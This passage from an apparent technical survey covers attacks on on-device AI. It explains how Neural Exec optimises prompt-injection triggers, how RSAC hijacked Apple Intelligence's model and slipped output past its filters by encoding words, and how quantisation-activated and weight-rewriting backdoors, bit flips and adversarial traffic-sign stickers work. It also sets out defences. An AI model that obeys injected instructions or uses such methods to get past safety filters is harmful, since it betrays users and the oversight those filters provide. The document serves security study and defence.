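Here c is the complete prompt, including the payload and trigger, rⱼ is the answer's jth token, and n is the answer's length. P is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The factor (n − j)² gives most of the weight to the start of the answer, because the rest of the answer depends on it. In a 100-token answer, the tenth token has 81 times the weight of the ninetieth.

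The search starts with random tokens, typically 15 before the payload and 5 after it. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient on a batch of prompts to estimate how much it would help to swap each token in the trigger for any other in the vocabulary. The estimate is rough because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is not a small change. The attacker therefore picks at random from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each resulting trigger and keeps the best one. The search usually takes 150 to 250 rounds. Pasquini's team adapted it from GCG, which other researchers designed for jailbreaks.

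Averaging over many examples makes the trigger universal, meaning it works with new payloads and in prompts the attacker has never seen. The researchers drew payloads from a set of about 50,000 instructions and assembled prompts from parts that could be combined in roughly a million ways, covering tasks that included translation, question answering and work on code. An attacker can therefore compute one trigger and reuse it with different instructions for different victims.

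The trigger also has to survive the app's processing. Many apps cut long documents into chunks and give the model only those that seem relevant to the user's question. The cuts often fall at line breaks, so the researchers banned line breaks from the trigger. During the search, they placed the payload at random points in ordinary paragraphs, which favoured triggers that work regardless of the surrounding text. They also penalised triggers that changed a paragraph's embedding, the list of numbers the app uses to judge relevance.

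The method was tested on four open-weight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, using 100 new combinations of prompt and payload. The triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. An attempt counted as a success even if the model also completed the user's task.

That figure applies only when the payload has already reached the model. In a separate simulation of chunking and retrieval, about 80% of payloads got through intact with chunks of 500 characters, a common setting. If the two rates are independent, the whole attack would work about 73% of the time. However, the simulated attacker had wrapped the payload in a paragraph on the subject of the user's question, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what people will ask.

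Computing a trigger this way requires white-box access, but the trigger may also work on models to which the attacker lacks that access. The researchers hid a trigger made for the Mixtral model on one author's web page and asked HuggingChat, a public chat service, about him. The attack worked on Mixtral and on the site's other chat models. The test used only one payload and one question, so it shows that transfer can happen but not how often.

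### The attack on Apple Intelligence

In 2025 Pasquini and others at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, used Neural Exec against the on-device model in Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes the on-device model of that period as a model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple trained to work with 2-bit weights.

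RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes two filters that Apple appears to have placed around the interface that apps use to call this model. An input filter can reject a request before the model runs, and an output filter can withhold the model's answer. The researchers inferred this arrangement because Apple had published few details.

They assumed an app that processes outside material, such as emails, web pages or PDFs, and an attacker who controls some of it. They used a Neural Exec trigger to make the model follow the payload. To get the result past both filters, they encoded the forbidden words so that the filters didn't recognise them but the user's screen displayed them normally.

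In each of 100 trials, the researchers randomly combined a task for the app, an offensive sentence for the model to produce and a Wikipedia paragraph to surround the attack. The attack succeeded 76% of the time, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

RSAC doesn't say how its researchers obtained the trigger. The published method needs gradients, but as far as RSAC's researchers know, users and apps can't read the model's weights. The researchers may have computed the trigger on another model and relied on it also working on Apple's. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that let registered developers run the base model's files on a Mac or Linux machine and train adapters for it. Training an adapter involves backpropagation through the base model, so the toolkit could probably have supplied the gradients, though RSAC doesn't mention using it. Apple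 has since ended the toolkit, and the last release doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems.

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple hardened its systems against it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which came out on 24 March 2026. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness. The Register, a technology news site, asked Apple about the fix but got no answer, so it is unclear whether the update blocks only the encoding or also makes the model harder to hijack. If it blocks only the encoding, the attack might work again with the words disguised in another way.

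RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using vulnerable apps. It extrapolated from the number of App Store reviews by assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, so the estimate is very loose. The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026) misreports this as "up to 1 million apps".

The 76% measures only whether the model produced an offensive sentence. The researchers also told The Register they had verified that the attack could create an entry in the user's contacts. An attacker could, for example, save their own number under the name "mom". RSAC's warnings about health data and family videos go further than its published tests, because those risks depend on what each app lets the model read and do.

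### Are small models easier to fool?

The Register also reports that Apple's model is easier to attack than a large cloud model because it is small. This seems plausible, but the evidence on jailbreaks is mixed.

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters from 15 families. They put 70 harmful questions to each model using 12 methods, from asking directly to automated attacks. The average success rate across the 12 methods exceeded 40% for 61% of the models. More than a third of the models answered over half of the questions when asked directly.

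Comparing models from different families mixes the effects of size and training, because each developer has its own data and methods. Comparing different sizes from the same family is fairer. The table includes two larger models that the researchers tested for reference. The SimpleAdaptive attack combines an elaborate written template with an optimised string of tokens.

| Model | Direct request (%) | SimpleAdaptive (%) | Average of all 12 (%) |
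|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2, 1.6B | 76 | 80 | 68 |
| StableLM 2, 12B | 19 | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 36 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 24 | 60 | 50 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 23 | 70 | 41 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 20 | 96 | 41 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 21 | 47 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 27 | 89 | 39 |
| Gemma 3, 270M | 13 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 23 | 93 | 39 |

In the StableLM and Qwen3 families, the larger models refuse direct requests more reliably. But the SimpleAdaptive attack works better on the larger model in every family. Wang and colleagues think the smallest models often fail to understand a complicated attack and give an irrelevant answer, which counts as resistance. Across all 59 models, size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (0.11).

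Other benchmarks also give conflicting results, including two summarised in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026). HarmBench, which tested models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, found no link between size and robustness within a model family. Another study found that most small models were less robust than large ones and that size mattered more for jailbreaks than for direct requests, which is nearly the opposite of Wang's result.

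Training has a clearer effect on how often attacks succeed. Wang's team tested MiniCPM-2B before and after an extra stage of training on people's preferences between answers, and the success rate was 42% without that stage and 61% with it. The researchers suspect that the preference data favoured helpful answers and included too few refusals. They also tested two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on a larger model's answers, which included examples of reasoning about safety. Attacks on those models succeeded only 7% and 2% of the time.

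Jailbreaking a weak model may also be of little use to an attacker. The harmful answers from the more vulnerable model families were often repetitive, and one model, when asked how to hurt people, just repeated generic phrases. The automated judge still counted such answers as successes.

These experiments tested jailbreaks on models without tools or outside documents, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. A model could refuse every dangerous question and still follow an innocent-looking instruction in an email. Better comprehension could make a model more vulnerable to injection, since it has to understand an injected instruction to carry it out.

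### Does quantisation weaken safety training?

Wang and colleagues found that quantisation made Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to attack. They tested three common quantisation methods, and the best lowered the attack success rate by 15.9%. Quantisation helped most against attacks that use gradients. They suggest that it suppresses some of the noise that such attacks exploit.

*MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence for compressed models, takes the opposite view. It calls quantised models "far more susceptible" to jailbreaks and prompt injection, because rounding erodes the fine distinctions they use to recognise hostile input. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) also cites earlier work in which quantisation severely damaged safety when models wrote free-form answers.

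The amount and method of quantisation may explain much of the disagreement. According to a review of earlier studies in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), moderate rounding after training may improve resistance to jailbreaks, while excessive rounding can weaken it. Quantisation-aware training tends to weaken safety. Safety varies more from one method to another in smaller models.

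Current phone models combine several of these risk factors. Apple's 2025 model was small, used 2-bit weights and went through quantisation-aware training, and Google's phone version of Gemma 4 is similar. Wang's results for Qwen2.5 therefore don't reliably predict how either model behaves. Heavy quantisation doesn't have to weaken refusals, because a vendor can test and repair safety after compressing a model. Separately, quantisation can activate behaviour that someone planted in a model beforehand.

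### What changes when the model can act

A hijacked model that only writes summaries can insult or mislead the reader, but one that can use other apps can do a lot more. At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple demonstrated a new Siri planning a World Cup watch party. According to *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026), Siri fetched the match schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, drafted an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat.

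For assistants of this kind, Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together expose an assistant to data theft: it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The watch party required all three. A malicious page in the search results could have contained instructions for the assistant to look for other information and send it to someone other than the user's friends.

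The trifecta is a good test for data theft, but it misses some other attacks. To save a false number under "mom", an attacker needs only a model that reads untrusted content and has permission to edit contacts. No private data has to leave the phone until the victim calls the number.

Mobile agents read whatever is on the screen, so they are exposed to more outside text than an assistant that summarises one document. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies an attacker who can write only what any user can, such as a comment or a profile biography, and who doesn't alter the agent, the app or the operating system. Its method takes an ordinary screenshot, finds the areas that hold other people's content, generates text that suits the context, and selects convincing examples. The agent sees the result on the same screen as the app's real buttons and can't reliably tell the two apart.

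A benchmark for such attacks has to check what the agent does as well as what it writes. *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) presents AgentHazard, a framework that inserts misleading third-party content into Android apps and tests how agents with different underlying models respond. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) covers attacks through emails, text messages, web pages, social media posts and local files. In its tests, the user's request is always harmless and the attacker can't change the agent's instructions, so a harmful action counts as the agent's failure. It records separately how the malicious text arrived and what damage followed. This is useful for designing defences, because the same text message could lead to a wrong tap in one app and a payment in another.

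### Filters and guard models

Wang's team tested four lightweight defences that act on the prompt. A perplexity filter checks for text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as the strings that gradient searches produce. Llama Guard 3-1B is a small model that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. Retokenisation splits the prompt into different tokens to break up an optimised string. A self-reminder adds an instruction to answer responsibly.

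| Defence | Measured effect on attack success | Cost or known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Close to zero for GCG; almost no change for attacks in natural language | Misses fluent, persuasive prompts |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Roughly halved for most attacks; only 2% lower for SimpleAdaptive | Needs memory and time for a second model |
| Retokenisation | Down to about 20% for most attacks | Can garble ordinary requests; still 20–60% on weaker families |
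| Self-reminder | At most 16% lower | Helps least where the model's own safety training is weak |

The guard model uses some of a phone's limited memory and processing power. A billion parameters at 4 bits each take up about 0.5 GB, nearly half as much as the phone version of Gemma 4 E2B, and the phone has to run the prompt through both models. Retokenisation needs no second model, but it made one model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft". That counts as a successful defence, but the same kind of error would frustrate someone asking how to report identity theft.

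The researchers ran the same attacks with and without the defences. An adaptive attacker, who knows which filter is in place, could look for prompts that also pass it, so success rates in practice may be higher.

These defences are also poorly suited to stopping injection. Apple's filters, as RSAC describes them, look for unsafe content, and a request to add a contact contains none. A perplexity filter might catch a Neural Exec trigger, which looks like gibberish, but tracking links and bits of code in emails and web pages also look improbable. A list of known triggers would help even less, because two triggers that Pasquini and colleagues made for the same model with the same settings shared only 5% of their tokens.

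### Separating instructions from data

As a more direct remedy, *Not an A11y* recommends that agents treat everything on the screen as untrusted data, not as commands, unless the user has explicitly authorised it. This rule is hard to enforce because the user's instructions and the text on the screen enter the model in the same form.

Labels alone don't seem to stop these attacks. Some prompts in the Neural Exec experiments marked each outside passage as content and named its source, but the triggers were still very effective. Many models also use special markers to show where an instruction begins. Pasquini's team barred their search from using the exact markers, but it often found close imitations that appeared to serve the same purpose. An app that removes only the exact markers would miss these. The researchers recommend filtering similar strings too, although this may damage legitimate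 documents, particularly ones containing code. They also recommend giving future models markers that ordinary text can't reproduce. This requires changing the model, and an attacker who can't forge a marker could still persuade the model in plain words.

### Permissions and confirmation

Ordinary software can restrict what the model can do, even after an attack succeeds. RSAC notes that the impact of its attack depends on the data and functions the developer has given the model. If an email summariser has no access to contacts, no trigger can make it add a contact. For the actions it covers, this protection is more dependable than a filter because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

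A developer can apply Willison's test by removing one of the three abilities. For example, an assistant that reads private messages could lose the ability to send anything while it handles a web page. This makes the assistant less convenient. The Siri demonstration needed messages, the web and a group chat in a single task, and separating them would have left the user to do part of the work. Permissions also can't prevent harm within the allowed task. A summariser must be able to write a summary, and an attacker can make that summary recommend a fraudulent website.

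Asking the user to confirm an action is a compromise. The assistant can prepare an invitation, but the user must approve it before it is sent. This works best for rare, consequential actions such as payments. If every tap needs confirmation, people will probably stop reading the requests, and the assistant will save them little time.

Confirmation also depends on an accurate description of the action. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can mislead the user, so the operating system should display the actual recipient, amount or phone number instead. Even then, a user may approve a request to save a new number for "mom" because the screen doesn't show that the number came from a stranger's email.

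## Can attackers change the model itself?

An attacker who can alter a model can plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, or make the model less accurate or slower for everyone. Neither requires computing a new adversarial example for every input. The attacker can make the change before the developer releases the model, after it has shipped, or in the device's memory while it runs.

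### Backdoors in downloaded models

A malicious publisher can plant a backdoor in a pre-trained model that app developers then build on. The usual method is to poison the training data. The attacker adds a trigger t to some of the training pictures, changes their labels to a target label c, and trains the model to minimise:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x ⊕ t), c)

Here L is the loss, y is a picture's correct label, and x ⊕ t is a picture with the trigger added. The left-hand sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures, while the right-hand sum trains it to output c whenever the trigger is present.

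Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tested a simple backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner of a picture. They retrained four common image classifiers, which then gave the attacker's label to 89–95% of pictures with the square. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. A developer who already knew the model might notice a 12-point drop, but a malicious publisher can advertise the lower figure as the model's normal accuracy.

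Further training can remove a backdoor. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which retraining stopped 94.1% of backdoor attacks. But many app developers retrain only the last few layers, which leaves most of the publisher's weights in place. Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse look for a label that the model will output after unusually small changes to the input, because a trigger creates such a shortcut to its target label. These tools work best when every poisoned picture contains the same trigger.

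A digital signature on the model file proves who published it and that nobody has changed it since. It does not protect against a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model before signing it.

### Backdoors that quantisation activates

A developer can test a downloaded model thoroughly and still miss a backdoor that becomes active only after quantisation. In the earlier example, with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 3, quantisation turned a weight of 0.137 into the integer 10, which decodes to 0.14. Any weight between 0.13 and 0.15 becomes the same integer, so an attacker can change the original weight within that range without affecting the quantised model.

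Suppose a trigger makes the model add up 100 of these weights, and the backdoor activates if the total exceeds 13.5. The attacker sets every weight to 0.1305. At full precision, the total is 13.05 and the backdoor stays inactive. After quantisation, each weight decodes to 0.14, so the total is 14 and the backdoor activates. Ordinary rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so 100 of them would typically shift the total by only about 0.06. Because the attacker chose weights that all round up, the total shifts by 0.95.

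The survey by Huang and colleagues describes a backdoor of this kind that Ma and colleagues designed for image models. The backdoor exploits the standard conversion to 8-bit weights for phones and is undetectable in the full-precision model. The attacker only has to supply the full-precision model, because the developer activates the backdoor by converting the model.

Egashira and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to misbehave, for instance by writing insecure code, and calculated the range in which each weight could vary without changing its quantised value. They then trained the misbehaviour away at full precision while keeping every weight within its range. The resulting model behaved normally until somebody quantised it. A 2025 attack did the same for GGUF, a file format many people use to run language models on their own computers. GGUF's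 conversion is more complicated, so the attacker has to estimate the ranges from the rounding errors. These attacks endanger people who quantise models from untrusted publishers. They are less relevant to Gemini Nano or Apple's models, which the vendors train and quantise themselves.

The obvious precaution is to test the quantised file that will ship. This should catch a model that writes insecure code for everyone, but it will miss a backdoor like Ma's unless the test includes the trigger. A developer can also add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. In the example, many of the weights would fall below 0.13 and decode to 0.12, so the errors would no longer all be in the same direction. Too much noise would make the model less accurate, and an attacker who expected the noise could leave a wider margin.

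### Models that waste power

A malicious publisher can also train a model to use more energy, an attack called sponge poisoning. Many networks turn negative values into zeros between layers, and some chips save time and power by skipping multiplications by zero. The publisher trains the model to produce fewer zeros while giving the same answers.

The effect depends heavily on whether the chip skips multiplications by zero. Suppose a layer requires 100 multiplications and 60 of them involve a zero. A chip that skips these performs only 40. If poisoning reduces that 60 to 20, the chip has to perform 80, twice as many. A chip that never skips zeros performs all 100 in both cases, so the attack makes no difference.

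According to Huang and colleagues, Zijian Wang's team was the first to adapt sponge poisoning to on-device models. The team ran poisoned models on mobile processors with a continuous stream of inputs and found that energy use and delay could rise without any loss of accuracy, so an accuracy test would miss the attack. A developer could measure speed and power on each type of chip the app supports, but would need a clean model of the same design to recognise an unusual result.

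### Adding a branch to a shipped model

Once a model has shipped, an attacker can extract it from their own copy of the app, alter it and put it back. They usually don't have the developer's training data. Li and colleagues designed an attack, DeepPayload, that doesn't need this data because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second path from the model's input to its output.

The new path contains a small detector that looks for the trigger. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so Li's team built one from ordinary arithmetic that phone runtimes already support:

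output = m · t + (1 − m) · f(x)

Here f(x) is the original model's output, t is now the output the attacker chose, and m is 1 if the detector's score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model classifies photos as cats or dogs and the trigger is a red alert icon. For an ordinary photo of a cat, m is 0 and the model outputs "cat". If the icon is in the photo, m is 1 and the model outputs "dog", whatever the original layers calculated.

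The detector has only 30,625 weights. To train it, the researchers took five photos of the trigger and pasted them into thousands of public pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. They asked 30 people to photograph triggers of their own. The detector recognised 89% of the photos with an alert icon on a phone screen, 73% of those with a face mask, and 58% of those with a handwritten letter T. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's overall accuracy for the alert icon, which also counts the trigger-free photos it correctly ignored. The added branch lowered the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and took less than 2 milliseconds to run.

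In a face authentication app, the attacker can set t to the numbers the model produces for the phone owner's face. Anyone who holds up the trigger then passes as the owner. Li's team demonstrated this in a simple app and made an app for blind users read out a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

### Rewriting the weights

Anyone who opens the altered model in a viewer can see the extra branch. Wei and colleagues designed an attack, BARWM, that keeps the model's structure and changes only its weights. They rebuilt each model in training software, collected pictures that matched its labels, and retrained it on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. A second network produced the triggers by hiding a short string in each picture. The pattern differs from picture to picture, which is meant to defeat tools that look for one shared trigger.

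The table shows their results for 11 models from real Android apps. For comparison, they also retrained the models with two simpler triggers and built their own version of DeepPayload.

| Attack | Triggered pictures given the attacker's label (%) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.2 |
| White square | 95.3 | 90.8 |
| Fixed faint noise | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| DeepPayload | 83.9 | 87.9 |
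| BARWM | 96.4 | 91.2 |

BARWM was hardly more reliable than a white square, so its main advantage is that the trigger is harder to see. That advantage is limited, because the image quality that Wei's team measured on ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of about 12 brightness levels out of 255, more than the 8 that adversarial example experiments often allow. The team also added the triggers digitally, but an attacker who wanted to fool a live camera would need a trigger that survives being printed and photographed. The method the team adapted was designed for that, but they didn't test it with printed triggers.

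BARWM did more damage to four standard ImageNet models, lowering their accuracy by 2.7 to 8.8 points. DeepPayload lowered accuracy on the two largest by 35 and 37 points, compared with about one point in Li's tests. Wei's team suggests that deeper networks are more sensitive to the added branch. False alarms from the detector seem more likely, because the branch runs alongside the original layers without changing them. Both networks also lost about 54% of their correct answers, as one would expect if the same detector were misfiring on both.

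To retrain a model, an attacker needs suitable pictures and has to know what the model's outputs mean. Wei's team found 40 image classifiers in the apps they collected but could identify the labels well enough to attack only 11.

An attacker can avoid retraining by calculating new values for selected weights. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, argued that researchers had neglected attacks on models already deployed to users. TYPHON, which Huang and colleagues describe as the first practical attack of this kind on phone models, rebuilds the model in a writable form and overwrites chosen weights. It can plant a backdoor or make the model less accurate. It is difficult to find the few weights that control the behaviour and change them without damaging everything else.

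The survey gives no success rate for TYPHON, but a related tool shows that shipped weights can often be rewritten. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to add watermarks, hidden marks that let a developer prove ownership. It worked on 327 of 403 apps (81%), though accuracy could fall by up to 12.8% when the researchers had no labelled data.

*MalModel* shows that attackers can also hide ordinary malware in a model's weights. In one app, the hidden malware could read text message records and take screenshots. The attack worked on 41% of the apps with on-device models, and accuracy fell by as little as 0.35%. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, detected none of the altered apps.

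### Changing the code around the model

An attacker can ruin a model's answers without changing the model. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the code that prepares pictures in apps built with ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made AI features. This code records each picture's width, height and rotation. If the attacker changes the recorded rotation, the model receives a sideways or upside-down face.

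The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, only how to find the right code, which uses recognisable constants even when the developer has disguised the names. Sang and colleagues report that they managed to insert the attack code in 261 of 320 apps (82%), which they count as success. In the two apps they use as examples, face detection and selfie segmentation (separating a person from the background) stopped working. Changing the recorded size also affected how long face detection took.

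This attack has no trigger and affects every picture, so users would probably notice that the feature had stopped working, whereas a backdoor would be much harder to spot. A check that covers only the model file would still miss the altered code, because the file hasn't changed.

### How would the altered model reach a victim?

To replace a model inside an Android app, the attacker normally has to repackage the whole app. Li and colleagues tried this with 116 apps from Google Play, and 54 (47%) still ran without crashing, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. The attack failed on another 34 because they were protected against repackaging, for example by a check that the app still carried the developer's signature. It failed on the remaining 28 mostly because the researchers' tool didn't support their models, which a more persistent attacker could probably fix.

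Android won't install the altered app as an update to the genuine one, because the attacker can't sign it with the developer's key. The altered app is therefore most likely to reach victims through a third-party app store, and Sang's team says such stores rarely check whether an app is genuine.

Some apps make it easier to replace the model. If an app downloads its model over an insecure connection, an attacker on the network can substitute another file. If it keeps the model in storage that other apps can write to, a malicious app can replace the model. Li's team described both possibilities but didn't measure how many apps were exposed. Protection against repackaging wouldn't necessarily help in either case, because the attacker doesn't change the app itself.

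An attacker who can persuade someone to install a repackaged app could add ordinary spyware to it, so altering the model makes sense mainly when the attacker wants to control the model's decisions or avoid detection. VirusTotal flagged none of the apps that Li's team had altered, because the program code hadn't changed. Someone who wants to bypass a check on their own phone, such as a parental control, can install the altered app themselves.

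### Checking the model before it runs

The simplest defence against tampering is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. The app calculates the model's hash when it loads the file and stops if the result differs from the expected value. A signature also lets the app verify that the expected value came from the developer. This works well against a substituted download, because an attacker on the network can't change the app, but less well against repackaging, where the attacker can rewrite the app and remove the check.

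Verified boot protects the check at a lower level. It compares the operating system's files with the vendor's signature each time the device starts. This covers models stored among those files, but not models that apps install or download later. It also can't stop an attacker who breaks in after start-up. Many stronger defences need too much computing power for microcontrollers, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey that describes secure boot, a similar check at start-up, as still practical on them.

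*MMGuard* (Hua, Li and Wang, 2021) ties the app and model together so that neither works properly without the other. It subtracts a secret key from some of the model's weights. If the true weight is 0.14 and the matching key value is 0.50, the file stores −0.36, and the app adds 0.50 back each time it runs the model. Someone who copies the file into another app gets wrong answers. MMGuard also replaces the app's runtime with a version that checks the model's hash at start-up. In the paper's demonstration, an app with a tampered model stopped without giving an answer.

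The tool added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up time across five networks, from about 110 for MobileNet to 950 for ResNet50. It added at most 16 milliseconds to each later run. Hua and colleagues report that it protected 37 of 58 real apps (64%) without help from their developers. Huang and colleagues give the total as 43, which would make the success rate 86%. Most failures involved file formats or operations that the tool didn't support. It protects convolutional layers, so it didn't work for some text models.

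MMGuard uses secure storage or a server to hold the expected hash and the information needed to make the key, but the comparison still runs inside the app. An attacker who can modify the runtime could skip it, as Huang's survey points out. A server can request proof that the device's software is unmodified, which is harder to fake than a check inside the app.

### Flipping bits while the model runs

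An attacker can change a model even after it passes every check at start-up, because its weights sit in the device's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. This lets the program change data it has no permission to write.

One flipped bit can change a weight drastically. The integer 10 is 00001010 in eight bits. Flipping the leftmost bit turns it into −118, which decodes to:

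0.02 × (−118 − 3) = −2.42

If the model stored the original weight, 0.14, as a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping the most damaging bit would turn it into about 9,200. Quantisation therefore limits the harm from a single flip, but some quantised models keep a few critical numbers at higher precision. Flipping 14 of the more than 58 million bits in a quantised DenseNet121, an image classifier, can cut its accuracy from 85% to 10%, no better than guessing. Flipping two sign bits in a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a large language model, can reduce its accuracy from 78% to zero.

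A model compiled into machine code is still vulnerable to bit flips. *Unveiling Single-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables* (2023) presents a tool that searches compiled models for vulnerable bits. Its attacks exploit the model's structure in the compiled program, so they avoid some of the strong assumptions behind attacks on weights.

Besides knowing which bit to flip, the attacker needs to find a memory cell that can be made to flip and get the target data stored there. In 2025 an attack called GPUHammer did this on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers. A single flip ruined the accuracy of image classifiers. The main risk is on machines where several customers share a card.

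Phone memory can be vulnerable too. In 2016, an attack called Drammer used Rowhammer to get root access on Android phones from an app with no special permissions. It didn't target a model, so the evidence that bit flips can ruin a running model comes mainly from server and desktop hardware. An attacker with root access could overwrite the weights directly, and on a phone there would often be easier options than flipping bits in a model.

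Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. The usual design repairs one flipped bit per block and detects two, so an attacker who flips more in the same block may still succeed. Full error correction is common in servers but rare in phones, though many newer memory chips correct some errors internally. A developer can add protection in software by storing spare copies of the most critical weights or by repeating the hash check while the model is in use. Frequent checks would slow the model and use more power, and any flip between two checks would still affect the answers.

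## Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

An attack on a real product succeeds only if the model can be fooled, the altered input still works when it reaches the model, and someone has a reason to attack it. Researchers often demonstrate the first condition and write as if the other two followed. The SafetyCore experiment met the first two, since Google Messages blurred the altered pictures, but it provided no evidence that anyone outside research wanted to carry out such an attack.

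### What happens to a perturbation on the way

A perturbation is the change δ that the attacker adds to an input. In many experiments, researchers pass the altered input straight to the model. In practice, an app may compress and resize an altered picture first, or a camera may have to photograph a print of it.

JPEG compression can erase the small changes an attacker makes to a picture. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step for a fine pattern is 20 and the attacker raises the pattern's strength from 0 to 6, rounding returns it to 0. The steps are usually largest for fine patterns, which people hardly notice and which many perturbations rely on. Guyomard and colleagues therefore avoided JPEG for their SafetyCore pictures.

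Resizing can also weaken an attack. Shrinking a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 merges about 18 columns into one, and pixel changes in opposite directions cancel out.

A camera adds blur and noise and adjusts the exposure, and the colours it records depend on the printer and the weather. Distance also removes detail. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 125 pixels at 10 metres but only 25 at 50 metres. At 50 metres, each pixel covers 3 cm of the sign, so any finer pattern blurs away.

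The viewing angle matters too. In slides from 2024, Hammel shows a perturbation that made a classifier label a stop sign as a 50 speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence. When he applied the same perturbation to a photo of the sign in a different pose, the classifier labelled it a stop sign with 98% confidence.

### Designing a pattern for many conditions

The usual remedy is to optimise the perturbation over many random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises:

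E_T[L(f(T(x + δ)), y)]

Here T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or blur, and E_T is the average over all of them. L is the loss, as before. At each step, the attacker draws perhaps 30 transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves in the average direction. Changes that help under only one transformation mostly cancel out, leaving those that help under many.

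An attacker without access to the model's gradients can run a similar search by trial and error. Hammel recommends simulating the scene on a computer, because finding a good arrangement of stickers can take millions of attempts.

A pattern that works outside the laboratory has to be more visible. Suppose the toy detector from earlier receives its photo from a camera that averages every block of 4 by 4 pixels. The attacker can then only brighten or darken each block as a whole, although some of its 16 weights are positive and others negative. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, each brightness level of change has about a quarter of its former effect, so the harmless photo that needed a change of 2.4 levels to set off the alarm now needs almost 10. Neighbouring weights in a real network are usually related, so the increase may be smaller, but every extra condition rules out some patterns.

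*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers do not have to make their changes imperceptible. They can use larger stickers, which survive noise better, and passers-by may mistake a patterned sticker for graffiti.

### Stickers against cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. The best test of whether such results generalise is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They don't say which four, but list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

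The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks, in which stickers stop a car from recognising a real sign. They rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE, three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They computed each attack on two public surrogate models, because the cars' own models were secret. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

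Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two worked every time, and both were stop-sign attacks on the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The transfer rates in those papers were also a poor guide to success on the road. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

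Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to what they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. Stickers that work for most of the approach can therefore fail, because one clear detection is enough for the system to store the sign. Let pᵢ be the chance that an attack works during the ith stretch of road, where each stretch is just long enough for the system to store a sign:

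hiding a real sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

inserting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

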